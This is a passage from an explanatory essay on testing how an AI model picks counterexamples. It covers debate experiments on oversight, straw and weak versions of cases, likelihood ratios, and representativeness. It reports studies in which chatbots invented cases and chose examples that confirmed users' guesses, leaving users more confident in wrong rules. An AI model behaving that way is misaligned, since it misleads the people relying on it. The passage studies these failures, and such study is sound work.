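Above that, these judges would have done better with the single adviser. The true break-even point may be lower, because people who knew the adviser was usually right would probably follow it more often. As with the Wikipedia claims, an opponent helps mainly on questions where the AI is often wrong.

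In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges who heard a debate went from 41.3% right beforehand to 57.6% afterward, while those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, but the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. It finished less than eight points above 50%, so debate reduced the regress problem only slightly.

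Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. Most other models' accuracy changed little. An AI judge would also be another system whose choices the reader has to take on trust.

Stronger debaters may make the judge's job harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four games in which a weaker system supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

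### Opponents with the same blind spots

Both experiments with human judges used two copies of the same model. The copies had opposite instructions but the same training, so anything one had never learned was also unknown to the other. Suppose a model misses a particular failing firm 30% of the time. If a second model missed it equally often but independently, both would miss it 9% of the time. If the second model had the same gaps as the first, both would miss it 30% of the time, and the second would add nothing.

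It is then not enough for someone to want the truth known, because the AI that would benefit from the failing firm has no information about it. Search habits could cause the same problem. If a model tends to look for cases that fit its guess, an instruction to oppose the four-day week would make that tendency useful, but it wouldn't help either model find a kind of workplace that both had overlooked.

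Using different models should help, and Carro and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They put AI judges on panels of seven, gave some a true background belief and others a false one, and let them discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the panels tended to drift towards error, because judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed models from several companies, and gave them different personas, tended to drift towards the truth. Their minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. These models were judges rather than debaters, and the mixed panels differed in personas as well as models, so the result doesn't show how much a different opponent would find.

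Shared blind spots are especially harmful if readers take agreement between AIs as confirmation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to go along, while wide disagreement confused people.

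That favours using one well-chosen opponent, but it also means that an opponent that finds no counterexamples can mislead the reader. If the second AI searches for failed four-day weeks and finds none, the reader will probably feel surer than before, although both AIs may have relied on the same press releases.

### How much of the regress survives

The argument's conclusion is correct for counterexamples that come with no explanation. A single firm offered this way barely changes the reader's estimate, and a second or third that the AI picked in the same way would change it little further.

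But the corrections can stop at a fact that a reader, or someone acting for her, can look up, such as whether output fell at the one firm two AIs still disagree about. She may still doubt that the list was complete or that the opponent knew enough. She would need a better list or a different model, rather than another chosen example, to settle those doubts.

Most chatbot answers don't draw on a list of cases, and no opponent chooses the counterexamples. Nearly all of the regress therefore remains when the reader wants to know how common failures are. It is worth the AI saying how it searched and how many firms it looked at, but the reader has little way to check this. If the AI has described the failing firm accurately, she can still use it to see how a four-day week might go wrong at a workplace like hers.

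## Straw versions and how to test a counterexample's strength

A manager can learn from a failing firm only if the AI describes it accurately, and she may get the wrong idea if the AI passed over a worse failure. Suppose the AI claims that a four-day week doesn't hurt output, and its search has turned up two firms where output fell. An accountancy firm produced 12% less over a year and went back to five days. A design studio produced 1% less for one month. Each of these sentences would then be a poor counterexample:

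| Fault | What the AI writes | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | "An accountancy firm had some teething problems." | It produced 12% less for a year and gave up. |
| Weak man | "A design studio produced 1% less for a month." | This is true, but the AI also knew about the accountancy firm. |
| Hollow man | "Some firms reportedly fell apart within weeks." | The AI found no such firm. |
| Outside the claim's scope | "A factory that opened three days a week during power cuts made less." | This is true, but the claim is about four-day weeks. |

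The first three names come from philosophers who study bad arguments. In *The straw man fallacy*, Walton describes a *straw man* as misrepresenting someone's commitments to refute that person's argument. A firm used as an example has no commitments, so the equivalent fault is misdescribing what happened to it. The result is a *straw version*, which is easier to dismiss than the real case.

Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added a form of straw man that need not contain a false statement. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, summarises it as misrepresenting the state of a whole debate by picking a relatively weak opponent to answer. Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, call this the *weak man*. In one of their examples, a speaker gives several reasons for eating local food, including its benefits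 for local farmers. Her critic replies only that the fuel savings are tiny, then calls the whole movement "loco". He may be right about the fuel, but he hasn't answered her other reasons.

In a *hollow man* argument, someone makes up a silly view, attributes it to an opponent too vague to identify, and refutes it. Aikin and Casey say that the phrase "some say" is often a sign of one. A person usually does this on purpose, but a language model can invent a failing firm by accident, with the same effect on the reader.

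Mentioning a weak case can still be reasonable. Aikin and Casey allow it when it clears away a bad argument that many people believe, but object when it closes the discussion too early or makes the other side look incompetent. Bryan Caplan, an economist quoted in *what are the limits of the weak man*, ranks criticisms of a group's foolish views by whether none, some, many or most of its adherents hold them. By that standard, an AI could reasonably discuss the design studio if most critics of the four-day week cited it. It would have to add that the accountancy firm did much worse.

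An AI can also make a counterexample look stronger than it is, for instance by calling the studio's 1% dip "a collapse in productivity". Aikin and Casey call doing this to an argument the *iron man*. In a 2012 television interview, the journalist Lesley Stahl asked the politician Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax increases, and Cantor denied that Reagan ever raised taxes. A blogger then defended Cantor by substituting a better claim, that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office. This made Stahl look ill-informed, although she was right that Reagan raised taxes.

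### What straw versions do to an audience

Straw versions seem to persuade mainly people who aren't paying much attention. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) describes a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which people chose between two fictitious candidates for public office after reading their statements. One candidate's statement either did or didn't include a straw man. The straw man made no difference across the whole sample or when the election was in the participants' own state, but it made people like the candidate more when the election was in a distant state.

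Wording can alert readers to a distortion. In *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments on how phrasing affects whether people accept a straw man. According to Younis, work by this group found that people accepted a straw man less readily when it began with the French word *puisque* ("since"). The group also found that people agreed less with a speaker who used a straw man than with one who made a comparable fair reply.

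Younis's own three experiments, each with 200 people, separated persuasion from reputation. Participants read six short exchanges about which of two charities to support. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated A's case accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it, before arguing for the other charity. B's argument was the same in every version.

When B misrepresented A's case, people rated B about 0.35 points less trustworthy and B's reply 0.67 points less reasonable, on a seven-point scale, than when B didn't restate it. But misrepresentation made no detectable difference to whether people agreed with B or which charity they would choose. Younis suggests that people judged B's argument on its merits and B's conduct separately. Restating A's case accurately had no detectable advantage for B over leaving it out.

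These results offer little reassurance about readers of AI answers, because Younis's participants could see what A had actually said. In a preliminary test, 81 people rated the accuracy of B's restatements, giving the misrepresentations an average of 2.54 out of 7 and the fair versions 4.88. Someone who reads that an accountancy firm had "teething problems" has nothing to compare this with. Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that people can detect a straw man only if they know the correct version. Talisse and a co-author, quoted in The Non Sequitur's *The weak man*, similarly say that the weak man works only if the audience doesn't know the best arguments. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know it well.

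Readers' prior opinions may also affect how they judge a straw man. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, expected people to accept straw men that suited their politics and recognize those that didn't. They tested this with a memory task, ratings and interviews, and concluded that how people evaluate a political argument is distinct from whether they can identify the fallacy in it. A reader who rates an argument highly therefore hasn't necessarily checked it for distortion.

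### Strength as a likelihood ratio

To test whether the AI picked a good counterexample, a developer needs a measure of how good it is. *Strength* is how far a counterexample should lower belief in the claim, once somebody has described it accurately and answered it as well as the facts allow. A *likelihood ratio* measures this by comparing how probable the case is if the claim is false with how probable it is if the claim is true:

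$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{case} \mid \text{claim false})}{P(\text{case} \mid \text{claim true})}$$

The reader divides her odds in favour of the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged, and a ratio above 1 lowers it. If the ratio is below 1, the supposed counterexample supports the claim. This can happen when the counterexample is weak and the reader knows that the AI looked for the strongest one.

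Suppose the claim is that shortening the week rarely hurts output, and a reader gives it an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1. A program then draws one firm at random, and its output has fallen by 10%. Output falls for many reasons, so perhaps 15% of firms would see such a fall even if the claim were true. If it were false, 60% would. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.60}{0.15} = 4$$

Her odds drop from 4 to 1 to even, so she should now give the claim a 50% chance.

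The AI looks into the firm and learns that its biggest customer went bankrupt that month. Suppose that losing such a customer is enough to cause a fall of this size 90% of the time, however many days people work. In the remaining 10%, the original chances of 60% and 15% apply. If the bankruptcy was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.60}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.960}{0.915} = 1.05$$

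This good reply brings her confidence back up to 79%, almost where she started. The facts about the firm's output haven't changed, but given the reply, they are nearly as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

The reply would fail if the customer had left because nobody answered its calls on Fridays, rather than because it went bankrupt. Its departure would then be part of the harm caused by the shorter week. Redefining the four-day week to exclude the firm, as Lakatos's Delta redefined polyhedra, replaces the original claim with a narrower one, so it doesn't reduce the ratio for the original claim either.

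A reply can weaken a counterexample before anyone has confirmed the reply is true. Suppose the reader doesn't know whether the customer went bankrupt, and would have put the chance at 50% before she heard about the firm's output. The ratio is then about 1.5, and she ends at 73%. So an AI that offers a plausible but unchecked excuse for a failure can remove most of the failure's force as a counterexample, and it should check its replies as carefully as its cases.

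The ratio also depends on how the AI found the case. In the earlier example about whether most of the forty firms had succeeded, the ratio was 3.0 for a failing firm drawn at random but only 1.05 for one the AI had searched for.

A searched-for case can still be strong evidence for a narrower question. The call centre that closed on Fridays is weak evidence about most firms, but a manager with phones to answer wants to know whether output would hold up at her own workplace. She might expect a similar workplace to have trouble 80% of the time if hers would, and 20% of the time if hers wouldn't. The likelihood ratio for her question would then be 4, assuming the AI picked the call centre because it resembled her workplace, before looking at its results.

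### Checking the facts and the scope

The simplest test is to open the source and compare it with the AI's description. The checker confirms that the firm exists, that it moved to a four-day week, and that output fell by the stated amount for the stated time. She then looks for anything the AI left out that affects the counterexample's strength, such as the firm's decision to go back to five days. Finally, she checks that the claim covers the firm and that the AI applied the same definition to its supporting examples.

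The effort is worthwhile because, as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found, AI tools often cite pages that don't support their statements.

The risk of invention also limits how strong any unchecked counterexample can be. In principle, one failing firm refutes the claim that every firm keeps up its output, because the case would be impossible if the claim were true. But suppose that an AI asked for a failure makes one up 10% of the time when there are none. The reader sees only the AI's report, which could appear even if the claim were true, so the ratio can't be higher than

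$$\frac{1}{0.10} = 10$$

If she started at 50%, she should still give the claim a 9% chance. A check that cut inventions to 1% would raise the limit to 100 and could lower that chance to 1%.

Checking the facts can expose a straw man, a hollow man or a case outside the claim's scope, but not a weak man. Every statement about the design studio is true, and a checker who reads only the page about it won't learn about the accountancy firm.

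### Looking for a stronger case

Detecting a weak man requires a second search. A person or another model gets the claim, but not the AI's counterexample, and looks for the strongest case against it. A third party then checks the facts of both cases and compares their likelihood ratios. If the second search found the accountancy firm and the AI showed the studio, the AI should replace the studio with the firm or at least mention the firm.

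The searcher should not see the AI's choice because it could anchor her judgment. Someone who has just read about a 1% dip may stop at a 3% fall and think she has found something serious.

The test can prove that a stronger counterexample exists but can't rule one out. Two models with similar training may miss the same firms, and no search will find a failure that nobody recorded. A second search that finds nothing stronger is more convincing if the searcher used different sources and has found hidden failures in other tests. A developer could measure the searcher's ability to find such failures by choosing claims with known serious counterexamples and counting how many it finds.

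People can also disagree about which case is strongest. The accountancy firm had the larger fall, but the manager of a design studio might learn more from the smaller fall at a studio like hers. Anyone comparing the cases therefore has to specify whether the question is about firms in general or a particular reader's situation. The strongest case may also be very unusual, so if an answer includes it, readers also need to know how common such failures are.

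### Asking people who reject the claim

People who think the four-day week is a mistake have a reason to know the best evidence against it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, drawing on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, advises critics to restate an opponent's view so clearly and fairly that the opponent would find no fault with it. Younis notes that this rule requires critics to restate the view accurately, not to improve it, though people often confuse the two.

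A developer can apply the rule by showing sceptics the AI's counterexample without the AI's reply to it. She asks whether the description is accurate and whether they would use the case themselves. She also asks which case they would prefer, because a sceptic may politely accept a weak example while knowing a much better one. If eight out of ten sceptics prefer the accountancy firm, the AI has probably picked a weak man.

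Approval from opponents is not a guarantee, however. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) challenges the common assumption that a straw man can't fool the person it misrepresents. Sceptics who have heard the "teething problems" version often enough may come to think it is their whole case. They may also approve an exaggerated failure because it helps their side. Their answers should therefore supplement the fact check.

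The developer should ask sceptics who have studied or tried the policy, including some who reject it for different reasons. A manager whose own trial failed may know what went wrong, while someone who dislikes shorter weeks on principle may know no cases.

### The ideological Turing test

It is easier to write a case that someone will approve than one that could pass for their own. Caplan proposed the harder test on Econlib (2011), after the economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan called it an *ideological Turing test*, after the test in which a computer tries to pass for human.

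Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan thought that being able to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their supporters do was a sign of objectivity and wisdom, though not a perfect one. He also thought that a fair test had to compare intellectuals with other intellectuals in the same field.

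To test the AI's counterexample, the developer could ask five informed sceptics of the four-day week to write down the case they would use against it. She then adds the AI's case and asks other sceptics which of the six came from someone who doesn't share their view. If they can't tell, each has a one-in-six chance of picking the AI's case. Among 60 judges, an average of 10 would pick it by luck, and 16 or more would do so only about 3% of the time. So if 20 of the 60 pick it, something about the AI's case distinguishes it from the others.

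Judges may pick out the AI's case for reasons unrelated to its strength. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), the libertarian Ilya Somin describes an early attempt in which he wrote liberal arguments. More readers judged it a failure than a success. He thought this was partly because they already knew he was a libertarian and because he hadn't used much aggressive rhetoric. An AI's tidy prose could make its case stand out in the same way. One editor should therefore rewrite all six cases in the same style, and the judges shouldn't know that an AI wrote one of them.

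A case that passes the test resembles what sceptics say, but it may still be weak. If sceptics usually cite a firm whose failure had nothing to do with working hours, the AI can pass by repeating their mistake. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so imitation may be easier for them than judging which evidence matters.

In the experiment with Wikipedia claims, GPT-3.5 sometimes even argued for a claim it was asked to oppose. Newer models took their assigned sides in the debates about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft, but those experiments measured whether judges reached the right answer, not whether people who held the assigned view would have recognised the arguments as their own.

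### Ratings by experts and by models

An expert can directly estimate a counterexample's strength by giving the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. These are how likely this result would be at such a firm if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Asking for both is better than asking for a rating from 1 to 10, because one expert may rate the seriousness of the failure and another the quality of the source.

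The expert also needs to know what "false" means. Suppose the claim is that 90% of firms keep up their output, and a program picks a firm at random and gets one that didn't. That result is five times as likely if only 50% of firms keep up their output as it would be if the claim were true, and nine times as likely if only 10% do. Two experts who agree about the evidence could therefore give different ratings because they have different alternatives in mind.

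Experts may have their own opinions about the four-day week, and Seremeta and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to find arguments more reasonable when they agree with them. A panel should therefore include experts from both camps, and the developer should look at how far apart their ratings are as well as the average. If supporters of the shorter week give the accountancy firm a ratio of 1.2 and critics give it 6, the average would hide the disagreement.

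Language models can rate thousands of counterexamples cheaply, but a developer has to find out what they respond to. A model judge may prefer a longer description, the first case it reads, or text that resembles its own writing. She can test for these biases by changing things that shouldn't matter:

- Swap the order of the two cases. If the judge's preference changes, it is responding to position.
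- Add true but irrelevant sentences to the weaker case. Its rating shouldn't rise.
- Rewrite the same case in another style, or have a different model write it. The rating should stay about the same.

She should also make a change that ought to affect the judge's assessment. She gives the judge a source about the accountancy firm and either an accurate description or the "teething problems" version. A good judge will mark down the straw version. Without the source, the judge, like an ordinary reader, may not notice anything wrong.

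Even a model's simple judgements need checking against people's. The model that judged citations for Narayanan Venkit and colleagues agreed only moderately with human raters. Its task, deciding whether a page supports a sentence, is easier than estimating how likely a firm would be to fail if a claim were false. Models also differ, as the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' debates did, so a developer can't assume that a check on one model applies to another.

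The model that chose the counterexample shouldn't also judge its strength. If that model has no information about the accountancy firm, it will probably select the design studio as the best available case when it writes the answer and again when it grades it.

### Why a persuasive case may not be strong

The remaining test is to measure how persuasive the counterexample is. One group of readers sees only the supporting examples, a second group also sees the counterexample, and the difference between the groups' average beliefs is the measure.

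Persuasiveness is a flawed measure of a counterexample's strength because readers don't respond only to the evidence. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Effect of persuasive arguments on attitude under various experimental conditions*, shows the results of a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman. The strength of the arguments affected people's attitudes more than the source did when the issue mattered to them personally, but the source had more effect when it mattered little to them. A weak counterexample from a respected newspaper could therefore persuade readers who care little about the issue more than a strong one from an unknown blog.

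Repetition has a similar effect. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques showed people arguments either once or twice. In all three studies, repetition made both weak and strong arguments more persuasive when people gave little thought to the content. An AI that mentions the design studio in its introduction and again in its conclusion might increase the studio's influence without adding any evidence.

Some psychologists have defined strength by its effect on people. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) explains. The article also cites O'Keefe's objection that if a supposedly strong message failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would find fault with the experiment rather than their theory, for example by deciding that the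 message wasn't strong after all. This definition may be useful for studying how people process messages, but it leaves no way to ask whether readers were right to be persuaded.

A likelihood ratio gives the developer something independent to compare their reactions with. Suppose that readers begin by giving the claim an 80% chance, and a randomly drawn failure has a ratio of 4. They should end at 50%. If they end at 75%, their odds have fallen only from 4 to 3, as though the ratio were

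$$\frac{4}{3} = 1.3$$

The case is stronger than readers think, so the AI may have described it unclearly or buried it under other details. If they then also read about the bankrupt customer, they should go back to 79%. If they end at 55% instead, they are treating the ratio as 3.3 rather than 1.05, and the AI needs to explain its reply better.

This comparison also shows when a reply persuades readers more than it should. If the AI only redefines the four-day week to exclude the firm, and readers go back to 79%, they have dismissed a counterexample that nobody has answered.

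The developer can calculate the ratio for the forty firms from the recorded results and the rule for drawing cases. But for most claims people bring to a chatbot, she would have to rely on experts' estimates, so a gap between the ratio and readers' reactions could mean the experts were wrong.

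## How to test whether counterexamples are representative

The accountancy firm that produced 12% less may be the strongest case against the four-day week, but a reader who thinks it is a typical failure will overestimate the damage. A developer should therefore also test the *representativeness* of the counterexamples, meaning how well the cases shown match all the relevant cases in kind and in proportion. The word can mean that a counterexample is typical of the exceptions, that the number of counterexamples is proportionate to how common exceptions are, or that a set of counterexamples covers the main kinds of exception.

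Suppose that 12 of the forty firms failed. At nine of them, work piled up and output fell by 1% to 4%. Two call centres, including the one that closed on Fridays, lost customers who couldn't reach them. The twelfth is the accountancy firm, where exhausted staff resigned. The AI could choose what to show in any of these ways:

| Sense of "representative" | What the AI shows | What the reader learns |
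|---|---|---|
| Typical | One firm where work piled up and output fell by 3% | What usually happens when a four-day week fails |
| Proportionate | Seven successes and three failures | How often it fails |
| Covering the main kinds | A firm with a backlog, a call centre and the accountancy firm | The different ways it can fail |

Each way of choosing counterexamples has a drawback. Showing only the typical failure wouldn't warn a manager who has phones to answer. If the AI aims for a proportionate answer by drawing three failures at random, there is a 38% chance that all three will be firms with backlogs. Showing one failure of each kind makes resignations look as common as backlogs, although backlogs caused nine times as many failures.

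The strongest counterexample may be the least typical one. A search for the strongest case finds the accountancy firm because it did worse than the other 11. If the AI searched 10,000 firms and 30% of them had failed, it would pick the worst of 3,000 failures, which would probably be even less typical.

If the AI shows a typical failure instead, the counterexample is again too mild, and a reader who sees a 3% fall may infer that nothing worse happened. The AI can avoid both mistakes in one sentence: "At most of the firms that failed, output fell by a few per cent, but one lost 12%."

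### Equal pairs and random draws

An AI that wants to look fair might pair each success with a failure. The pair looks the same whether 28 or 38 of the forty firms succeeded. A reader who sees one of each and treats them as random draws should expect, by Laplace's rule, a success rate of

$$\frac{1+1}{2+2} = 50\%$$

Two successes and two failures also give her an estimate of 50%. That is 20 points too low if 28 firms succeeded and 45 points too low if 38 did. When she saw three successes and no failures, she expected 80%, which was 10 points too high in the first case and 15 too low in the second. So pairing makes her estimate worse in both cases, and would improve it only if fewer than 26 of the forty firms had succeeded.

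Showing cases in proportion takes a lot of space. Seven successes and three failures exactly match a success rate of 28 out of 40, but matching 38 out of 40 takes 19 successes and one failure, and few people want to read about twenty firms. If the AI has room for only four cases, the closest match to 38 out of 40 is four successes, so a proportionate answer would contain no counterexample.

The AI could instead draw firms at random and show whatever comes up. If 12 of the 40 failed, the chance that five draws include no failure is

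$$\frac{28}{40}\times\frac{27}{39}\times\frac{26}{38}\times\frac{25}{37}\times\frac{24}{36} = 15\%$$

Ten draws would miss all 12 failures only about 1.5% of the time, but rarer failures are much harder to catch. If only two firms failed, five draws would miss both 76% of the time, and ten draws would miss both 56% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one failure, the AI would need eight draws if 12 firms failed and 31 if two did.

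A run of successes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all ten firms in a random draw succeeded, nine of the forty could have failed, because a draw of ten would miss all nine failures about 5% of the time. The AI should say that it drew ten firms and found no failures, not that there were none.

Random draws can also miss a whole kind of workplace. If four of the forty firms are call centres, ten draws miss all of them 30% of the time. The AI can prevent this by drawing separately from the offices, the shops and the call centres. It then has to report how many firms of each kind there are, or the reader may think the three kinds are equally common.

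Readers notice when a kind is missing, at least once they have seen enough cases. Hayes and colleagues ran a version of their island study with 225 people, using small rocks instead of birds. After two rocks, what people had been told about how the rocks were chosen made little difference. After six and twelve, those who believed that a robot had picked the rocks because they tested positive were much more doubtful than the others that large rocks would test positive, since they had seen no large ones. Similarly, someone who sees twelve successful firms, all offices, may reasonably suspect that shops do badly, unless the AI explains that it looked only at offices.

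### Examples that follow the user's guess

A random draw also has the advantage of not depending on what the user thinks. Batista and Griffiths's proof shows why this matters.

Their user has seen some data, $d_0$, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability based on it. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, with a chance equal to that probability, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot produces an example, $d_1$, by drawing from the cases one would expect if $h^*$ were true. She updates by Bayes' rule as though the example had come from the world. Her average belief in any hypothesis *h* is then

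$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) \;=\; p(h \mid d_0)$$

The fraction is her belief in *h* after she sees a particular example, and the sum to its right is the chance that the chatbot shows her that example. This chance equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. That leaves the belief she had before the conversation, and the truth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

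Suppose users think two claims are equally likely, one that four-day weeks succeed at 80% of firms and the other that they succeed at 20%. A user who names the first claim has an 80% chance of seeing a success, which raises her belief in that claim to 80%, and a 20% chance of seeing a failure, which lowers it to 20%. On average, she ends up 68% sure of the first claim, and users who name the second end up 68% sure of the second. Half of the users name each claim, so the average belief in the first is still 50%, but both groups have become more confident in the claim they named, whatever the real success rate is. If they keep naming the same claim, they eventually become almost certain of it.

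With examples drawn from the world, each user's belief would eventually settle on whichever of her hypotheses came closest to the truth.

The cancellation is exact only if users name each claim with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If people who were 70% sure of the first claim always named it, one example would raise their average confidence in it to 80%, even if the real success rate was 20%. As a group, they would then move away from the truth.

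If an AI always contradicted the user, what users learned would still depend on their guess rather than on how often each outcome occurs. Users who predicted success would see failures, and users who predicted failure would see successes.

### The number game with five chatbots

In the experiment, 557 people played a version of Wason's game in which the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then saw two more examples from GPT-5.1, which were supposed to fit the rule, and guessed and rated again after each one.

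Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot different instructions for each group. If someone guessed that the numbers went up by two, one version might reply with 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, and another with 2, 8, 14, which contradicts it. A third version took its examples from a prepared list of random even numbers. An agreeable version praised the user's thinking, and the default version had no instructions about which examples to choose.

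| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | Shown only in a graph |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who talked to the default chatbot became more confident, although about 94% of them ended with the wrong rule. They found the right rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

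The evidence for deliberately chosen counterexamples is weaker. The difference between 14.1% with contradicting examples and 8.4% with confirming ones could be due to chance. Contradicting examples did beat the default chatbot, but only on a preplanned one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. Contradicting examples had a much clearer effect on confidence. Among people who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points with contradicting examples and rose by 10.5 with confirming ones.

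Batista and Griffiths don't report a test of random examples against contradicting ones, the comparison that matters most here. A rough calculation from the percentages suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as 29.5% against 14.1% only about 1% of the time. They also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent for discovery, but they allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, which is generous when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%.

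More people also dropped out of the group with random examples, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group with confirming examples. Those who left may have been the most confused. But even if every dropout in the random group had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the group would still have found it. If the dropouts' confidence hadn't changed at all, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

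Random examples may have worked better because they ruled out more wrong rules. The triple 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps" and "increasing even numbers", so a user can replace one wrong rule with a similar one. A random triple such as 18, 4, 10 refutes all three. Similarly, if an AI answers the claim that four-day weeks work with one call centre where they failed, the reader may conclude that they work everywhere except at call centres. A random draw could turn up a different kind of failure, such as an office with a backlog.

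Most guesses were too narrow, as in the language models' version of the game, whereas the claim about four-day weeks is too broad. Nobody saw a triple that broke the rule, so someone who guessed "any three numbers" couldn't learn from the examples that the guess was wrong. A random draw can correct the claim about four-day weeks only if it comes from all the firms that tried the shorter week, including those whose output fell.

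### What readers infer from a mix of cases

*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) describes an experiment with a news report about American family farms in trouble, though most farms were not in trouble. One version gave only case histories of failing farms, another gave failing and successful farms in their real proportions, and a third used a blend of the two. People who read the proportionate version made the most accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, and those who read only about failures made the least accurate.

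The report also contained general information that could have corrected these estimates, and the researchers varied how precise it was. The case histories still affected the estimates, even when people gave them one or two weeks later. So when an AI writes "28 of 40 firms succeeded", its choice of examples may still matter.

A developer could measure this in AI answers by varying the mix of supporting examples and counterexamples in steps. *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994) used such a design with a report on carjacking. The cases ranged from minimally to extremely distorted, and the overall figures were either precise or vague. For the four-day week, the answers could range from seven successes and three failures, through five of each, to ten failures, with each version shown both with and without the total.

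### False balance with the full count in view

Showing one example from each side can mislead even readers who have the exact numbers. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) asked people to estimate the average critics' score of ten unnamed films. Critics agreed that five of the films were good and were divided about the other five. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received. Some people also read a line from the most positive review and a line from the most negative one, and they knew the lines had been chosen this way.

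In all three versions of the experiment, people who read the opposing lines distinguished slightly less sharply between good and mediocre films. In the first version, they gave the good films an average of 88.4 out of 100, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the counts. The effect was larger in the third version, where people had to rate each line before judging the film. The good films averaged 84.0 with the opposing lines and 88.9 without them.

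Koehler also gave some people two lines from typical reviews. Their ability to tell the films apart fell between that of the other two groups and was not clearly different from either. Although everyone saw the same counts, people who read typical lines rated the critics' agreement with one another at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.63 for those who saw only the counts and 2.53 for those who read extreme lines. The extreme lines made the critics seem more divided than the counts alone did, and the typical lines made them seem more united. An AI that shows only typical firms could likewise hide how much results vary.

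His last experiment used statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on. For example, 93% of the panel agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. On a statement about the minimum wage, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed. The 393 people in the analysis saw these percentages, and some also read one comment from each side. The comments made people see less agreement on the issues where the economists largely agreed, but barely changed their view of the divided issues. Those who read the comments were also less inclined to think that the agreement on issues like the carbon tax was strong enough to guide government policy.

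This is false balance, and it matches the arithmetic of pairing, in which the estimate is furthest off when nearly all the firms succeeded. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports a similar concern that falsely balanced coverage of climate change can lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. However, Koehler's participants judged how much experts agreed, and nobody has shown that readers treat a pair of firms the same way as a pair of economists.

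Koehler suggests that two opposing comments may lead people to picture the experts as two camps and estimate a split closer to half and half. If so, showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view should help. Putting the percentages before the comments instead of after them made no clear difference to perceived agreement, so moving "28 of 40" to the top of an AI answer may not be enough.

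### Making a stated total harder to ignore

A picture of the rates may work better than a sentence. Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) gave people cure rates and patient anecdotes, then asked them to choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty for a heart condition. Adding a pictograph, a diagram that shows the rates as rows of symbols, raised the share who chose bypass from 27% to 40%, which the researchers took to mean that the anecdotes had less influence. Quizzing people about the rates made no difference, with 27% and 28% choosing bypass. A chatbot could easily include a pictograph, for example by drawing forty squares and colouring 28 of them.

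The total must also suit the reader. If 28 of 40 firms succeeded but only two of the four call centres did, the overall rate is too optimistic for a call centre manager. But four firms are too few for a reliable rate, so the AI should give her both figures.

### Auditing many answers

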